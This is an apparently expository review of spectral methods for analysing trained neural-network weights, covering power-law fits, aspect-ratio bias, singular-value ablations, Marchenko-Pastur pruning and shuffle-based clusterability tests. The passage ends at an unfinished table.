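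Thamm and colleagues ran a formal test on eight layers. They fitted a power law to each, drew 2,500 synthetic datasets from power laws, fitted those in the same way, and checked whether the real data fitted unusually badly compared with the synthetic data. The test rejected the power law in five layers. In a sixth, VGG19's last dense layer, the p-value was 0.059, but a truncated power law, which falls off faster at large values, fitted clearly better. All eight layers had an exponent α between 2.07 and 3.02, well inside the recommended range, including one from a network that classifies only 55% of new CIFAR-10 images correctly.

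In *SETOL*, Martin and Hinrichs suggest that a study which found no power laws had probably not estimated α and the start of the tail jointly. This objection might apply to Thamm and colleagues' Hill plots, but it doesn't apply to their formal test, which used Clauset's method to choose the start of each tail and the same software package as WeightWatcher.

Martin and Hinrichs's stronger argument is that a finite matrix has a largest eigenvalue, so its tail has to end, and a truncated power law sometimes fits better for this reason. VGG19's last layer is consistent with that. However, the truncated law has an additional parameter and includes the ordinary one as a special case, so it can never fit worse. A better fit is therefore only modest support for the theory.

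The rejections also need some caution. Some of these layers have thousands of singular values, enough for a test to reject a power law over departures too small to matter in practice. But the synthetic data consist of independent draws, so any repulsion between the real eigenvalues would make the p-values too high. That would strengthen the rejections and weaken the evidence for a power law in the two layers that passed.

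The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Thamm and colleagues accept α as a "heuristic tool" for describing spectra but deny that it is a real property of the tail. Martin and Hinrichs say that nobody knows what spectrum a strongly correlated weight matrix should converge to, and that they use random matrices with power-law entries only as a guide. A summary number such as α can be useful even if the tail doesn't follow a true power law, provided that the number responds to training and not to something else.

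### How the shape of a matrix changes alpha

The value of α depends partly on the ratio of a matrix's dimensions. Hill's formula gives a finite value for any spectrum, including that of pure noise. Applied to the largest tenth of a Marchenko-Pastur spectrum, it gives about 6.5 for a square matrix and nearly 12 for a matrix with 512 rows and 100 columns. Neither matrix contains any structure, but their values differ by more than the width of the recommended range, 2 to 6.

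By the same calculation, noise should give an α of 7.5 for the first layer of Loftus's network, which has 784 inputs and 512 outputs, or 6.5 without the 1 at the front of Hill's formula. Loftus reports 6.5 for the untrained layer and so evidently leaves out the 1. On the scale that Martin and Hinrichs use, which includes it, the trained layers would have an α of about 3.1 with correct labels and 4.5 with shuffled ones. The network trained on shuffled labels performs at chance on new digits, but its layer's α is still between 2 and 6.

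*Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (Hu, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how this bias affects real networks. The last layer of a ResNet-18 classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in a hundred categories, is a 512-by-100 matrix. Its shape bunches its eigenvalues together, so the standard fit gives a high α and the layer looks undertrained even when it isn't. Martin and Hinrichs report a related effect in random matrices with power-law entries. Once the tails of the entries are light enough, the fitted α stops changing with them and settles at a value that depends on the aspect ratio.

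As a remedy, Hu and colleagues propose cutting every weight matrix into overlapping blocks with the same ratio of rows to columns, pooling their eigenvalues, and fitting α to the pooled set. They tested this on pruning, which deletes weights to make a model smaller, with an existing method that uses α to decide how much to delete from each layer. With 80% of the weights removed from the language model LLaMA-7B, the corrected α reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from 96.0 to 79.4.

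The correction can hide a signal that is spread evenly over the matrix, because the signal is weaker in each block. In the 4,096-by-1,024 noise matrix with a standard deviation of 0.02, a signal of strength 1.0 produces an outlier. In a 1,024-by-1,024 block, the same signal would have a strength of about 0.5, below the block's threshold of 0.64, so it would produce no outlier. To find out whether one particular layer differs from noise, it is simpler to compute α on random matrices of exactly that layer's size.

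### What makes the tails heavy

Martin and Mahoney attribute heavy-tailed spectra to correlations that the network has learned from its data. Other explanations focus on the training algorithm. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates the weights using small random batches, and this randomness can multiply the weights by factors that vary from step to step. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) shows that such repeated multiplication can make the distribution of the weights heavy-tailed, but leaves the effect on the spectrum as an open problem. *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD* (2020) treats heavy-tailed spectra as evidence that the weights are heavy-tailed too. That inference doesn't fit the Laplace-distributed weights that Martin and Hinrichs found in trained networks.

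*From SGD to Spectra* (2025) derives equations in which the squared singular values drift, fluctuate and repel each other under SGD. These equations lead to a distribution with a power-law tail.

A spectrum can develop a heavy tail without random batches. Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *From Spikes to Heavy Tails*, trained a small two-layer network on its whole dataset at every step, which removes the noise from batches. The task was to imitate a teacher whose output depends on a single direction in the input. With large enough steps, the first-layer spectrum had a heavy tail after ten updates. This happened with both plain gradient descent and Adam, a widely used optimizer that rescales each weight's update according to its recent gradients.

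In their account, the first large step adds an outlier that tends to line up with the teacher's direction, and further large steps mix the outlier with the bulk, whose edge decays until only a tail is left. The step size largely controls how long this takes. With Adam, a learning rate of 1 produced a heavy tail in ten steps, 0.1 needed 10,000, and 0.01 needed about a million. Selected layers in two standard image classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet-18, also developed heavy tails after ten full-batch steps, long before the networks had fitted their training data. A heavy tail therefore doesn't mean training is nearly complete.

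Liu (2026), in *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics*, ran 330 experiments with a similar setup and got a different result for plain gradient descent. Adam produced heavy tails, but gradient descent never did at the step sizes tested, even when it created an outlier. Different definitions of a heavy tail probably explain part of the disagreement. Liu counted a tail only if several measures agreed and the spectrum had spread beyond a lone outlier. Kothapalli and colleagues judged tails by the histogram's appearance and by fitted exponents, and they mention that one large outlier can strongly affect Hill's estimate.

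Adam does not produce a heavy tail from every kind of gradient. Liu proves that if every gradient changes the weights along the same single pair of input and output directions, Adam's updates also stay along a single pair, and no heavy tail forms. *A Full Adam Theorem for Spectral Heavy-Tail Onset* (2026) proves that heavy tails appear in an idealized Gaussian model of training, but explicitly does not claim this for arbitrary gradients.

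Heavy tails can still contain learned structure. *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022) describes a student network whose teacher depends on several input directions. After training, the space spanned by the top 100 singular vectors, which made up the heavy tail, aligned with the teacher's directions. Learning can also produce a spectrum without a heavy tail. In the two-layer model of *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2026), the signal from the teacher accumulates over many SGD updates and produces a Marchenko-Pastur bulk with separate outliers.

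The most useful control is Loftus's network with shuffled labels, because it went through the same kind of training but had nothing general to learn. In the first layer, memorization alone lowered the exponent α from 7.5 to 4.5, more than two thirds of the way to the value for correct labels. But in the large fully connected layer of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the exponent was 2.1 with correct labels and 6.1 with shuffled ones (on Loftus's scale), so a heavy tail did distinguish general learning from memorization in that layer.

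### Whether alpha predicts quality

The original case for using α to measure a network's quality came largely from comparisons between published networks, where more accurate models tended to have lower α. Those networks also differ in size, design and training, any of which could affect both α and accuracy, so a better test would change one factor at a time.

Loftus ran two such tests on digit classifiers. The first kept the architecture and training settings fixed and replaced between 0% and 100% of the training labels with random ones, with three networks at each of 21 noise levels. When Loftus predicted test accuracy at each noise level from the other 20, the exponent of one middle layer explained 98.4% of the variation. The best of the conventional measures, which depend on the overall size of the weights, explained 14.9%.

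The second test used only correct labels and 180 combinations of width, depth, learning rate and weight decay. α explained 16.7% of the variation, and the overall size of the weights explained 21.9%. Accuracy varied only from 91.1% to 98.6%, which makes prediction harder, but Loftus found the same weakness on CIFAR-10, where accuracy ranged from 62.7% to 78.8%.

With size and settings fixed, α measured how much of the training data was mislabelled. The first test can't show more than that, because label noise changed both α and accuracy, and Loftus averaged the three networks at each noise level before making the comparison. It didn't test whether α can pick out the best of several networks with the same data and settings. After calibration on artificial noise, α also estimated the rate of real mistakes in a set of human-labelled pictures, to within 3 percentage points when about 9% of the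 labels were wrong and to within 9 points when about 40% were.

In the experiments without batch noise, too, networks with heavier tails did not reliably perform better. Kothapalli and colleagues found that a lower α, which means a heavier tail, went with better predictions at moderate Adam learning rates, where α was between 2 and 2.5. At extreme learning rates, α fell below 1.8 and the predictions did not improve. Liu also found that test error did not fall steadily as the tails got heavier.

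Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, derive a different measure from Bayesian statistics. The version they applied to published image classifiers depends on the ratio between the arithmetic and geometric means of the last layer's eigenvalues. Lower values were associated with higher accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.71), and the measure predicted accuracy much better than α and related measures. The ratio is lowest when all the eigenvalues are equal, so the more accurate classifiers tended to have more even spectra in that layer, which is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that heavier tails are better. Neither this measure nor the older ones worked for vision transformers or for networks that use dropout, a common regularization method, before the last layer.

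The evidence is weaker for language models. The correlation was −0.66 across six Pythia models and −0.77 across six Qwen3.5 models. Randomly shuffling the order of six models gives a correlation at least that negative about 9% of the time for the Pythia value and 5% for the Qwen3.5 value. The models in each family also differ greatly in size, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters for Pythia, and larger models usually perform better regardless of their spectra.

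Wilson and colleagues avoided the problem of size by following single networks through training. In two ResNet-50 classifiers, their measure tracked test error closely, and the error was lowest at the intermediate heaviness their theory predicts. But to get this match they had to set one parameter using the weights from the point in training where test error was lowest, so someone without test data could not have used the measure to decide when to stop training.

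## Removing parts of the spectrum to see whether they matter

Ablation tests more directly whether a network uses the unusual part of its spectrum, which even a reliable correlation between the spectrum and accuracy would not show. If the singular values outside the Marchenko-Pastur range carry what the network learned, deleting them should reduce the network's performance more than deleting the same number from inside the range.

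To delete a singular value, a researcher sets it to zero and multiplies the three matrices of the decomposition back together. For an input x, this removes σᵢ(vᵢ·x)uᵢ from the layer's output, where σᵢ is the singular value and vᵢ and uᵢ are its input and output directions. The size of the change depends on both the singular value and the input's component along vᵢ. For example, deleting a singular value of 1.92 when the component is 3 changes the output by 5.76, as does deleting one of 0.64 when the component is 9.

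Deleting equal numbers of singular values doesn't change a matrix by equal amounts, even if the matrix is noise. In a 4,096-by-1,024 noise matrix, the largest tenth of the singular values holds about 19% of the sum of their squares and the smallest tenth about 3%. In a square noise matrix, the shares are about 31% and less than 0.1%. We should therefore expect deleting the top tenth to do more damage than deleting the bottom tenth, even before any learning has happened.

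### Where transformers depart from noise

Staats and colleagues ran this test on language models. They first compared the weight matrices of BERT (an older model that fills in missing words), Pythia-410m and Llama-3.1-8B with the Marchenko-Pastur law, using each matrix's own variance. The query matrices departed from the law more than the attention-output matrices did in all three models. In block 10 of Pythia and Llama, the query, key and value matrices all had large outliers, while the attention-output matrix stayed within the predicted range.

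The step that processes each word separately uses an up-projection matrix, which turns the residual stream into a longer list of numbers, and a down-projection matrix, which shortens the list again. More surprisingly, both matrices in block 10 of Pythia had some singular values above the range and others below it. In Llama, which has a third matrix in this step called the gate-projection, the gate- and up-projections also had unusually small singular values, but the down-projection did not.

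Singular values can fall below the noise range only in matrices that aren't square, because the range for a square matrix starts at zero. When the range starts above zero, training can single out a direction by shrinking its singular value below it. Llama's key and value matrices, which aren't square, also had singular values below the range.

To test whether the outliers were related to text, the researchers ran text through the models and computed the main directions in which each layer's inputs varied (the eigenvectors of the inputs' covariance matrix). For every input singular vector, they recorded its cosine with the best-matching eigenvector. In the up-projection of BERT's block 10, this cosine exceeded 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum and was much lower within the noise range.

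BERT's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so a random direction has a typical cosine of 0.036 with any one eigenvector. Its best match among 768 perpendicular eigenvectors averages about 0.12. With 768 random directions, the best match between any direction and any eigenvector would be only about 0.17. An overlap of 0.5 is therefore far above chance, although it leaves three quarters of the singular vector's squared length perpendicular to the matching eigenvector.

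However, random directions are a weak null model here. Each gradient step changes a weight matrix along the inputs the layer has just received, so training pulls the weights towards common input directions whatever the task, even if the labels were shuffled. In block 10 of Pythia, all the matrix types overlapped with the activations after only 1,000 updates, and the attention-output matrix later lost its overlap. The overlap is good evidence that the inputs shaped these directions, but weaker evidence that the directions hold something useful.

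A low overlap inside the noise range is also ambiguous, because a learned direction can be spread over dozens of singular vectors without matching any of them well. When two singular values are nearly equal, a tiny disturbance mixes their vectors, and in the 4,096-by-1,024 example neighbouring values are only about 0.001 apart. Outliers are farther from their neighbours, so their vectors are more stable.

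### Removing one tenth at a time

Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of each Pythia matrix by size into ten equal groups. They deleted one group from every matrix of a given type, such as all the query matrices, and measured how much the model's perplexity rose on a collection of books. Deleting the largest tenth raised perplexity substantially for every type. For the query, key and value matrices, the increase shrank steadily as the deleted singular values got smaller. The attention-output matrices were the least sensitive overall.

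In the up- and down-projections, removing the smallest tenth of the singular values did more damage than removing a tenth from the middle. This is the most convincing part of the result, because the smallest tenth contributes least to the weights, so removing it should do the least damage if all directions are alike. In a later version of the paper, Staats and colleagues treat random matrices as a "zero information hypothesis" and conclude that deleting the values outside the predicted range does far more damage than deleting values from the bulk.

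This contradicts the usual practice of treating large singular values as signal and discarding small ones. One possible explanation is that a layer shrinks a direction because its input is large there. The small singular value then multiplies a large component, so deleting it makes a noticeable change. The overlaps at the lower end of BERT's spectrum fit this explanation.

Staats and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning, a short period of further training on one task, makes small singular values more important. They fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and measured its accuracy. When they deleted the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning, accuracy stayed within the normal variation between five training runs, but when they deleted them afterwards, it fell sharply. They report that the smallest tenth can be the third most influential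 part of the spectrum after fine-tuning.

They infer that fine-tuning works largely through the small singular values, and warn that pruning a finished model might therefore undo its alignment. But fine-tuning can repair the damage only if the deletion comes first, so the accuracies would differ even if fine-tuning had stored nothing in the small singular values. A better test would return only those directions in the fine-tuned model to their earlier weights, so that any damage comes from losing what fine-tuning added. BoolQ accuracy also isn't a measure of alignment.

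The strongest reason for caution is in an appendix to the same paper. Staats and colleagues trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with its first two layers frozen at their random starting weights. The normal network reached 53.5% accuracy and the frozen one 46%. They then deleted singular values from the first two layers until they had removed 80% of the total. The normal network's accuracy was still 50%, but the frozen network's fell to chance.

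Deleting parts of the frozen layers did far more damage, even though those layers had learned nothing. The later layers had been trained on the particular random outputs of the frozen layers, so any large change made their input useless. Similarly, if a student network perfectly matched a random teacher, deleting the bulk of its spectrum would ruin it, although its weights look like pure noise. Damage from an ablation shows that the rest of the network depends on the deleted part, but not that training put anything there.

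### Matching the size of the change

A fair comparison needs a control that disturbs the network equally. The researcher picks the same number of input directions at random and deletes those instead. For each input, the researcher rescales the resulting change in the layer's output to the same length as the change from the original deletion. Running the rest of the network with each change and comparing the losses shows whether the original directions matter more than the size of the change would suggest. Repeating this with many random sets gives a p-value.

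Two deletions that remove equally large parts of a weight matrix can change its output by very different amounts on real text, because activations concentrate in certain directions. Matching the size of the change in the weights is therefore not enough. Two changes of equal length in a layer's input also generally produce changes of unequal length in its output, so a study has to report whether it matched lengths at the input or the output.

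Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, used a control of this kind on ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. The unembedding is the last matrix of a language model, and it turns the final activations into a score (logit) for each word or word piece (token) in the vocabulary. Only the conversion of logits to probabilities follows it, so no later layer can compensate for a change.

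Xu took the 5% of the unembedding's input directions with the smallest singular values and replaced each document's component along them with the average over other documents. As a control, Xu did the same in eight random subspaces of equal dimension and rescaled each change to the same length in the unembedding's input. Changes along the directions with the smallest singular values moved the logits less than the random changes did, as those values imply, but increased the loss several times as much in every model.

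The reason is that a singular value counts all tokens equally, while a prediction depends mainly on the few plausible ones. If δ is the list of changes to the logits, the squared distance they move is

D = Σ δₜ²,

where the sum runs over all tokens t and the δₜ average zero. For small changes, the effect on the predicted probabilities is approximately

F = ½ Σ pₜ(δₜ − δ̄)²,

where pₜ is the probability of token t and δ̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities.

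Suppose a model gives "cup" and "glass" a probability of one half each. Raising one logit by ε and lowering the other by ε gives D = 2ε² and F = ε²/2. The same change to two very unlikely tokens also gives D = 2ε², but F is almost zero. A direction can have a small singular value because most of the vocabulary hardly varies along it, but still separate the two most likely tokens. Xu found that the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values contained several times 5% of the squared difference between the weight vectors of the two most likely tokens.

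The effect varied considerably between documents. Depending on the model, only 47–68% of documents showed a larger total change in the predicted probabilities than under the random changes, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss. The effect disappeared when Xu flattened the predictions so that many tokens became plausible, as it should if the explanation is correct.

Model compression gives a practical version of the same test. Deleting the smallest 5%, 10% or 20% of the unembedding's singular values increased the loss more than deleting random subspaces of the same size, in all ten models. Xu also ranked the same directions by their estimated effect on predictions. Deleting the lowest-ranked 10% or 20% did less damage than random deletion, again in every model. Singular value decomposition therefore gives usable directions for compression, but the size of the singular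 values is a poor guide to which directions to delete.

This supports the claim that small singular values can matter, but it provides little evidence about the Marchenko-Pastur law. Xu's group of values is the smallest 5%, whether or not they lie outside the range expected from noise.

### Using the noise edge to prune a network

If everything below the upper edge of the noise range were noise, deleting it should be nearly harmless. Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2026) tested this on image classifiers in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution*. Their direct method fits a Marchenko-Pastur curve to each layer and removes weights from the part of the matrix below the fitted edge. They compared it with magnitude pruning, which sets the smallest individual weights to zero.

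They also developed a hybrid method. At low pruning levels, it uses magnitude pruning. At higher levels, it uses the fitted curve only to decide how much to remove from each layer, prunes too much, and then restores the weights that seem most useful. The table shows ImageNet accuracy after a short period of fine-tuning for a vision transformer that scored 85.11% before pruning.

| Weights removed | Magnitude | Noise edge | Hybrid |
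|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.16% | 85.14% | 85.17% |
| 50% | 81.67% | 82.57% | 83.37% |
| 70% | 67.44% | 71.53% | 78.01% |

Using the edge clearly helps at high pruning levels. At 70% pruning, it gains about four percentage points over magnitude pruning, but restoring selected weights gains more than another six. If the part below the edge were only noise, it should contain little worth restoring. Berlyand and colleagues don't claim that this part is only noise, and they describe the direct method as too coarse for modern vision transformers.

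Magnitude pruning is a useful comparison but not a null model for the edge. The spectral methods remove different amounts from different layers, which might help even if the edge had no special meaning. Shuffling these amounts among the layers would test this. Removing equally large random parts of each matrix would test whether the edge identifies the right directions within a layer.

The paper's guarantee doesn't require the deleted part to be noise either. If a deletion changes every logit by at most δ, any training image whose correct class led by more than 2δ is still classified correctly. Random-matrix theory is relevant because independent random weights usually have a small effect on the network's output for any fixed input, but a learned component with an equally small effect would be just as safe to delete.

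### Letting an optimizer choose the directions

*Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) selected directions by their effect on a task instead of their position in the spectrum. The researchers split the attention heads (the parallel units within each attention step) and the other matrices of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, into singular directions. They gave each direction an adjustable mask between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). An optimizer then closed as many masks as it could while keeping the model's predictions close to the original.

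They measured closeness by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical. The three tasks were to name the person who receives an object, complete a later year, and choose "he" or "she".

| Task | Directions masked | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's name | 91.3% | 0.21 | 70% / 79% |
| Later year | 95.2% | 0.23 | – |
| Pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 75% / 77% |

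In most of the matrices, a direction whose mask is closed receives activations from a slightly altered prompt with a different answer. It still carries everything the two prompts have in common, such as the grammar of the sentence, so a closed mask there means only that the model doesn't need that direction to tell the two prompts apart. Directions disappear completely only in the matrices that compute attention scores. These percentages therefore don't show that the model barely needs most of its weights.

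Ahmad and colleagues report that their learned masks gave a much lower KL divergence than keeping the largest singular directions or random ones, though their tables don't include those baselines. The comparison with random directions also favours the learned masks, because the optimizer fitted them to the task. A stricter control would be to rotate the singular directions at random and train masks on the rotated directions in the same way. If those masks worked equally well, the result would be due to the optimizer's flexibility rather than anything special about singular directions.

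A direction's singular value can be a poor guide to its importance for a particular task. In an attention head in GPT-2's last block, the direction with the largest singular value, 22.07, raises the logits of words such as "her" and "herself", but its mask in the pronoun task was almost zero. The direction was about equally active for prompts about men (0.755) and women (0.774), so it couldn't help the model choose between pronouns. A direction in another head had a singular value of only 9.15, but its activation changed from −0.273 to 0.652 between the two kinds of prompt, and the optimizer kept its mask fully open.

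### Unusual activations and redundant parts

Deleting a direction can also cause damage by giving later layers activations they never received in training. Setting a component to zero is often a poor way to represent "no information", because the component may have been far from zero on every input. Xu avoids that problem by replacing the component with its average, but the average can still form an unusual combination with the rest of the activations. Xu notes that changes of equal length, including the random ones, don't necessarily produce states that occur naturally.

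Swapping components between real inputs is gentler than removing them, because each component at least comes from real text. Xu also tested pairs of documents in which the second document's most likely next token was the second most likely for the first. Xu replaced the first document's component along the smallest directions with the second's. In almost every model, this moved the prediction towards the second document's most likely token, as the explanation predicts, and moved it further than random replacements of the same length did.

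Ahmad and colleagues made similar swaps in the pronoun task, exchanging the average activations for "he" and "she" prompts along the gender-related directions. At normal strength, this turned 83.5% of the model's "he" predictions into "she", but only 4.7% of its "she" predictions into "he". When they made the swap 20 times stronger, every prediction flipped. For the "he" prompts, the average difference between the two logits went from 2.5 in favour of the correct pronoun to 42 against it.

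A difference of 2.5 corresponds to odds of about 12 to 1, and a difference of 42 to odds of more than a billion billion to 1. No ordinary sentence would produce such an extreme prediction, so the amplified swap is weak evidence about how the model normally chooses pronouns. The swap at normal strength is better evidence that the directions influence the choice, although the weak effect on "she" predictions suggests that they aren't the whole mechanism.

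An ablation can also miss a part that matters if another part can do the same work. This probably happened in one attention head that Ahmad and colleagues studied on the year task. One direction gave its highest attention to the relevant year in 90.9% of prompts, yet its learned mask was almost zero. The optimizer kept five other directions, including one that picked out the year in only 72.7% of prompts. Because several directions did similar work and every open mask was penalized, keeping them all would have increased the penalty with little benefit.

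Deleting tenths of the spectrum one at a time can make an important tenth look unimportant, because another part of the spectrum may substitute for it. Deleting tenths in pairs would reveal some of these cases, if deleting both does much more damage than the two separate deletions added together. There are only 45 pairs of tenths for each type of matrix, whereas testing every pair of single directions in a matrix with 1,024 singular values would take more than half a million runs.

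## Shuffling a trained network's own weights

Trained weights often break the assumptions of the Marchenko-Pastur law, so a departure from the law may have nothing to do with how the weights are arranged. Shuffling avoids this problem by building the null model from the trained weights themselves.

An entrywise shuffle, in which any weight can move anywhere in the matrix, preserves the histogram of the weights, and therefore their mean, standard deviation, kurtosis, largest value and share of zeros. It also preserves the sum of the squared singular values, which equals the sum of the squared weights. It destroys structure that depends on which weights share a row or column, so if some rows have much larger weights than others, some columns resemble each other, or the zeros form blocks, such patterns appear in the shuffled matrix only by chance.

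If a trained layer differs from its entrywise shuffles, the arrangement of its weights matters, but the reason may be uninteresting. Stricter shuffles can rule out some of these reasons. Shuffling within each row keeps the set of weights going into each output neuron, and therefore the row's norm (the square root of its sum of squares). Shuffling within each column does the same for each input. Shuffling only the nonzero weights preserves the pattern of zeros, and so which neurons are connected.

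Suppose a layer with four inputs and four outputs has four 3s in its first row and zeros everywhere else. Its largest singular value is 6, the highest possible with these weights, because their squares add up to 36. Of the 1,820 ways to place four 3s in sixteen positions, 44 give a largest singular value of 6: the four full rows, the four full columns, and the 36 arrangements with a 3 at each corner of a rectangle.

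| Which weights move | Shuffles with a largest singular value of 6 |
|---|---|
| All weights, anywhere in the matrix | 2.4% |
| All weights, within their own column | 1.6% |
| All weights, within their own row | 100% |
| Only the nonzero weights | 100% |

The matrix passes the entrywise test at the 5% level (p = 0.024), but its p-value against the row shuffle is 1. The large singular value shows only that one neuron has much larger weights than the others.

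The same thing happens in large matrices. Dozens of singular values lay above 1.92 in the 4,096-by-1,024 noise matrix whose rows had two different standard deviations. An entrywise shuffle mixes the two kinds of row and brings the edge back to about 1.92, so all of those values would look like learned structure. A row shuffle leaves the edge near 2.10, so none of them would stand out.

A stricter shuffle isn't always better. Training may have concentrated large weights in a few neurons because the task required it, and a comparison with row-shuffled weights can't detect that.

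### Groups of strongly connected neurons

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, used shuffles to test whether trained networks divide into groups of neurons with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. They treated each neuron as a point and the absolute value of each weight as the strength of a connection. A standard method called spectral clustering then divided the neurons into 12 groups. They scored the result with the normalized cut, or n-cut:

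n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ).

Here W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the connections leaving group Xᵢ, and vol(Xᵢ) is the sum of the connection strengths at every neuron in the group. Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives the average share of a group's connection strength that leaves the group. The n-cut would be 0 for completely separate groups and about 11 for random groups in an evenly connected network.

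Their main networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and classified either handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Before training, these networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4, which means that about 86% of each group's connection strength was in connections to neurons outside the group. The researchers trained five networks in each condition and compared each one with 50 shuffled copies of itself. They shuffled the weights within each layer separately, then clustered each copy again. A network that scores below all 50 copies has a p-value of 1/51.

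The table shows the results for digits. Dropout switches off random neurons during training. L1 and L2 regularization penalize weights by their absolute values and their squares, respectively. Pruning set 90% of the weights to zero.

| Training | Mean n-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffles | Networks below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
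| L1 penalty | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 penalty | 9.64 | 9.39 | 1 of 5 |
| Plain, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout, pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 penalty, pruned | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 penalty, pruned | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |

The two baselines give opposite results for the L1 penalty. The unpruned L1 networks scored 9.06, well below any untrained network, so training seems to have made them more clusterable. But their shuffles scored 6.50, so the trained arrangement was much less clusterable than a random arrangement of the same weights. The shuffles probably scored lower because an L1 penalty leaves a few large weights among many tiny ones. When a shuffle scatters the large weights, some small groups of neurons end up almost disconnected from the rest, which gives a very low n-cut.

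Some networks trained with an L2 penalty also had almost disconnected groups, and their n-cuts were close to zero. Filan and colleagues considered these scores misleading and retrained the networks until the problem went away. They don't describe doing the same for the shuffled networks, so the comparison may be biased against the trained L2 networks.

For convolutional networks, the researchers treated each channel (the output of one filter) as a point and shuffled the strengths of the connections between channels. Most of the small convolutional networks scored below the untrained range, but none of the 40 pruned ones scored below all its shuffles. Of 50 larger networks trained on CIFAR-10, only ten scored below all their shuffles, and nine of those had both dropout and pruning. The larger networks trained without dropout, pruning or a penalty on the weights averaged 8.19, slightly below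 the untrained range of 8.45 to 8.63, while their shuffles averaged 3.82.

The results were more consistent for six published ImageNet classifiers, which the researchers compared with 100 shuffles each. Five scored below all 100 of their shuffles, and the sixth, Inception-V3, scored below 99. But some of the differences were tiny. ResNet-50 scored 4.125 and its shuffles averaged 4.185, a difference of 1.4%. The p-value is low because the shuffles hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.001. Inception-V3 had the lowest n-cut of the six, 2.91, but its shuffles averaged 2.94. Nearly all of its clusterability therefore comes from its architecture and the sizes of its weights, both of which the shuffle keeps.

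### What makes a network clusterable

To test whether the task affects clusterability, Filan and colleagues made pictures of two digits side by side. In one dataset, both digits were the same and the network had to name that digit. In the other, the digits could differ and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it might help to process the two halves separately. Pruned networks scored 0.72 below their shuffled versions on the sum task but only 0.11 below on the matching digits.

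With pictures of clothing, pruned networks were slightly more clusterable on the sum task than on the matching task when compared with their own shuffles, but less clusterable by raw n-cut. The sum networks had a higher raw n-cut (8.64 against 8.45), but the difference between the two tasks' shuffles was larger still, so the gap between the networks and their shuffles was slightly wider for the sum task (0.41 against 0.35).

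Scoring below its shuffles is a sign that a network has fitted its training data, even if it has only memorized them. The researchers trained networks on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels, which the networks couldn't learn. Training left the n-cut at about 10.3. Pruning lowered it to 9.34, but shuffles of the pruned networks averaged 9.33, so pruning had lowered the score only by changing the set of weight values. When the researchers used 3,000 random images and no dropout, all ten networks memorized their labels and scored below every shuffle.

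An earlier version of this work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), used four groups and 320 shuffles. Five of its ten CIFAR-10 networks without dropout were less clusterable than all of their shuffles, although the ten networks' average score of 2.06 was lower than the 2.3 to 2.45 of untrained networks.

The 2020 paper also used a stricter shuffle, which moved only the nonzero weights and so kept the network's topology (the pattern of connections). This tested whether pruning had lowered the n-cut simply by removing connections between groups, regardless of the sizes of the remaining weights. In the pruned digit and clothing networks shown, these shuffles had lower n-cuts than ordinary shuffles, and the trained networks had lower n-cuts still. So the pattern of connections explains part of the clusterability, especially with dropout, and the placement of large and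 small weights explains some of the rest.

Neither shuffle preserves each neuron's total connection strength, whereas the null model of Milisav and colleagues does preserve it for brain regions. This could matter for digits, because pixels near the corners are black in every picture. Weights from an input that is always zero get no updates from the data, so they can stay near their starting values while others grow. An entrywise shuffle mixes these weights with the larger ones across all the pixels, which could change the n-cut even if the network has no groups. A shuffle that preserved each neuron's strength would show how much of the effect remains.

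The results also depend on the number of groups. For pruned digit and clothing networks, results with 4, 7 or 10 groups were similar to those with 12, but with 2 groups none of the 40 networks scored below all of its shuffles.

Low n-cuts don't show that the groups have different functions. The 2020 paper tested whether they do in a clothing classifier by disabling the neurons of one group in one layer and comparing the loss of accuracy with the loss from disabling 100 random sets of the same size in that layer. For a few groups, the loss was more than one percentage point and larger than for any of the random sets. Many other groups were very small or had little effect.

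### Outliers that remain after a shuffle

Prakash and Martin instead look for unusual singular values in the shuffled matrix itself. After shuffling a layer, they fit a Marchenko-Pastur curve to the bulk of the eigenvalues and count those beyond its edge, allowing for Tracy-Widom fluctuations. They call these outliers correlation traps, a term from the theory of Martin and Hinrichs, and propose them as a sign of overfitting that anyone with a model's weights can check for.

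They tested the idea on three examples of grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to do well on new data only much later. A small network learned to classify digits from 1,000 training pictures, a one-layer transformer learned to add numbers modulo 113, and an eight-layer model in the style of GPT-2 learned to combine pairs of made-up facts.

When training continued long after grokking, accuracy on new data fell while accuracy on the training data stayed high. Prakash and Martin call this anti-grokking. The digit classifier ended at about 50% on new pictures, and accuracy on modular addition fell from an average of 97% to 68%. The table shows the average number of outliers per shuffled matrix in each phase.

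| Matrix | Before grokking | Grokking | Anti-grokking |
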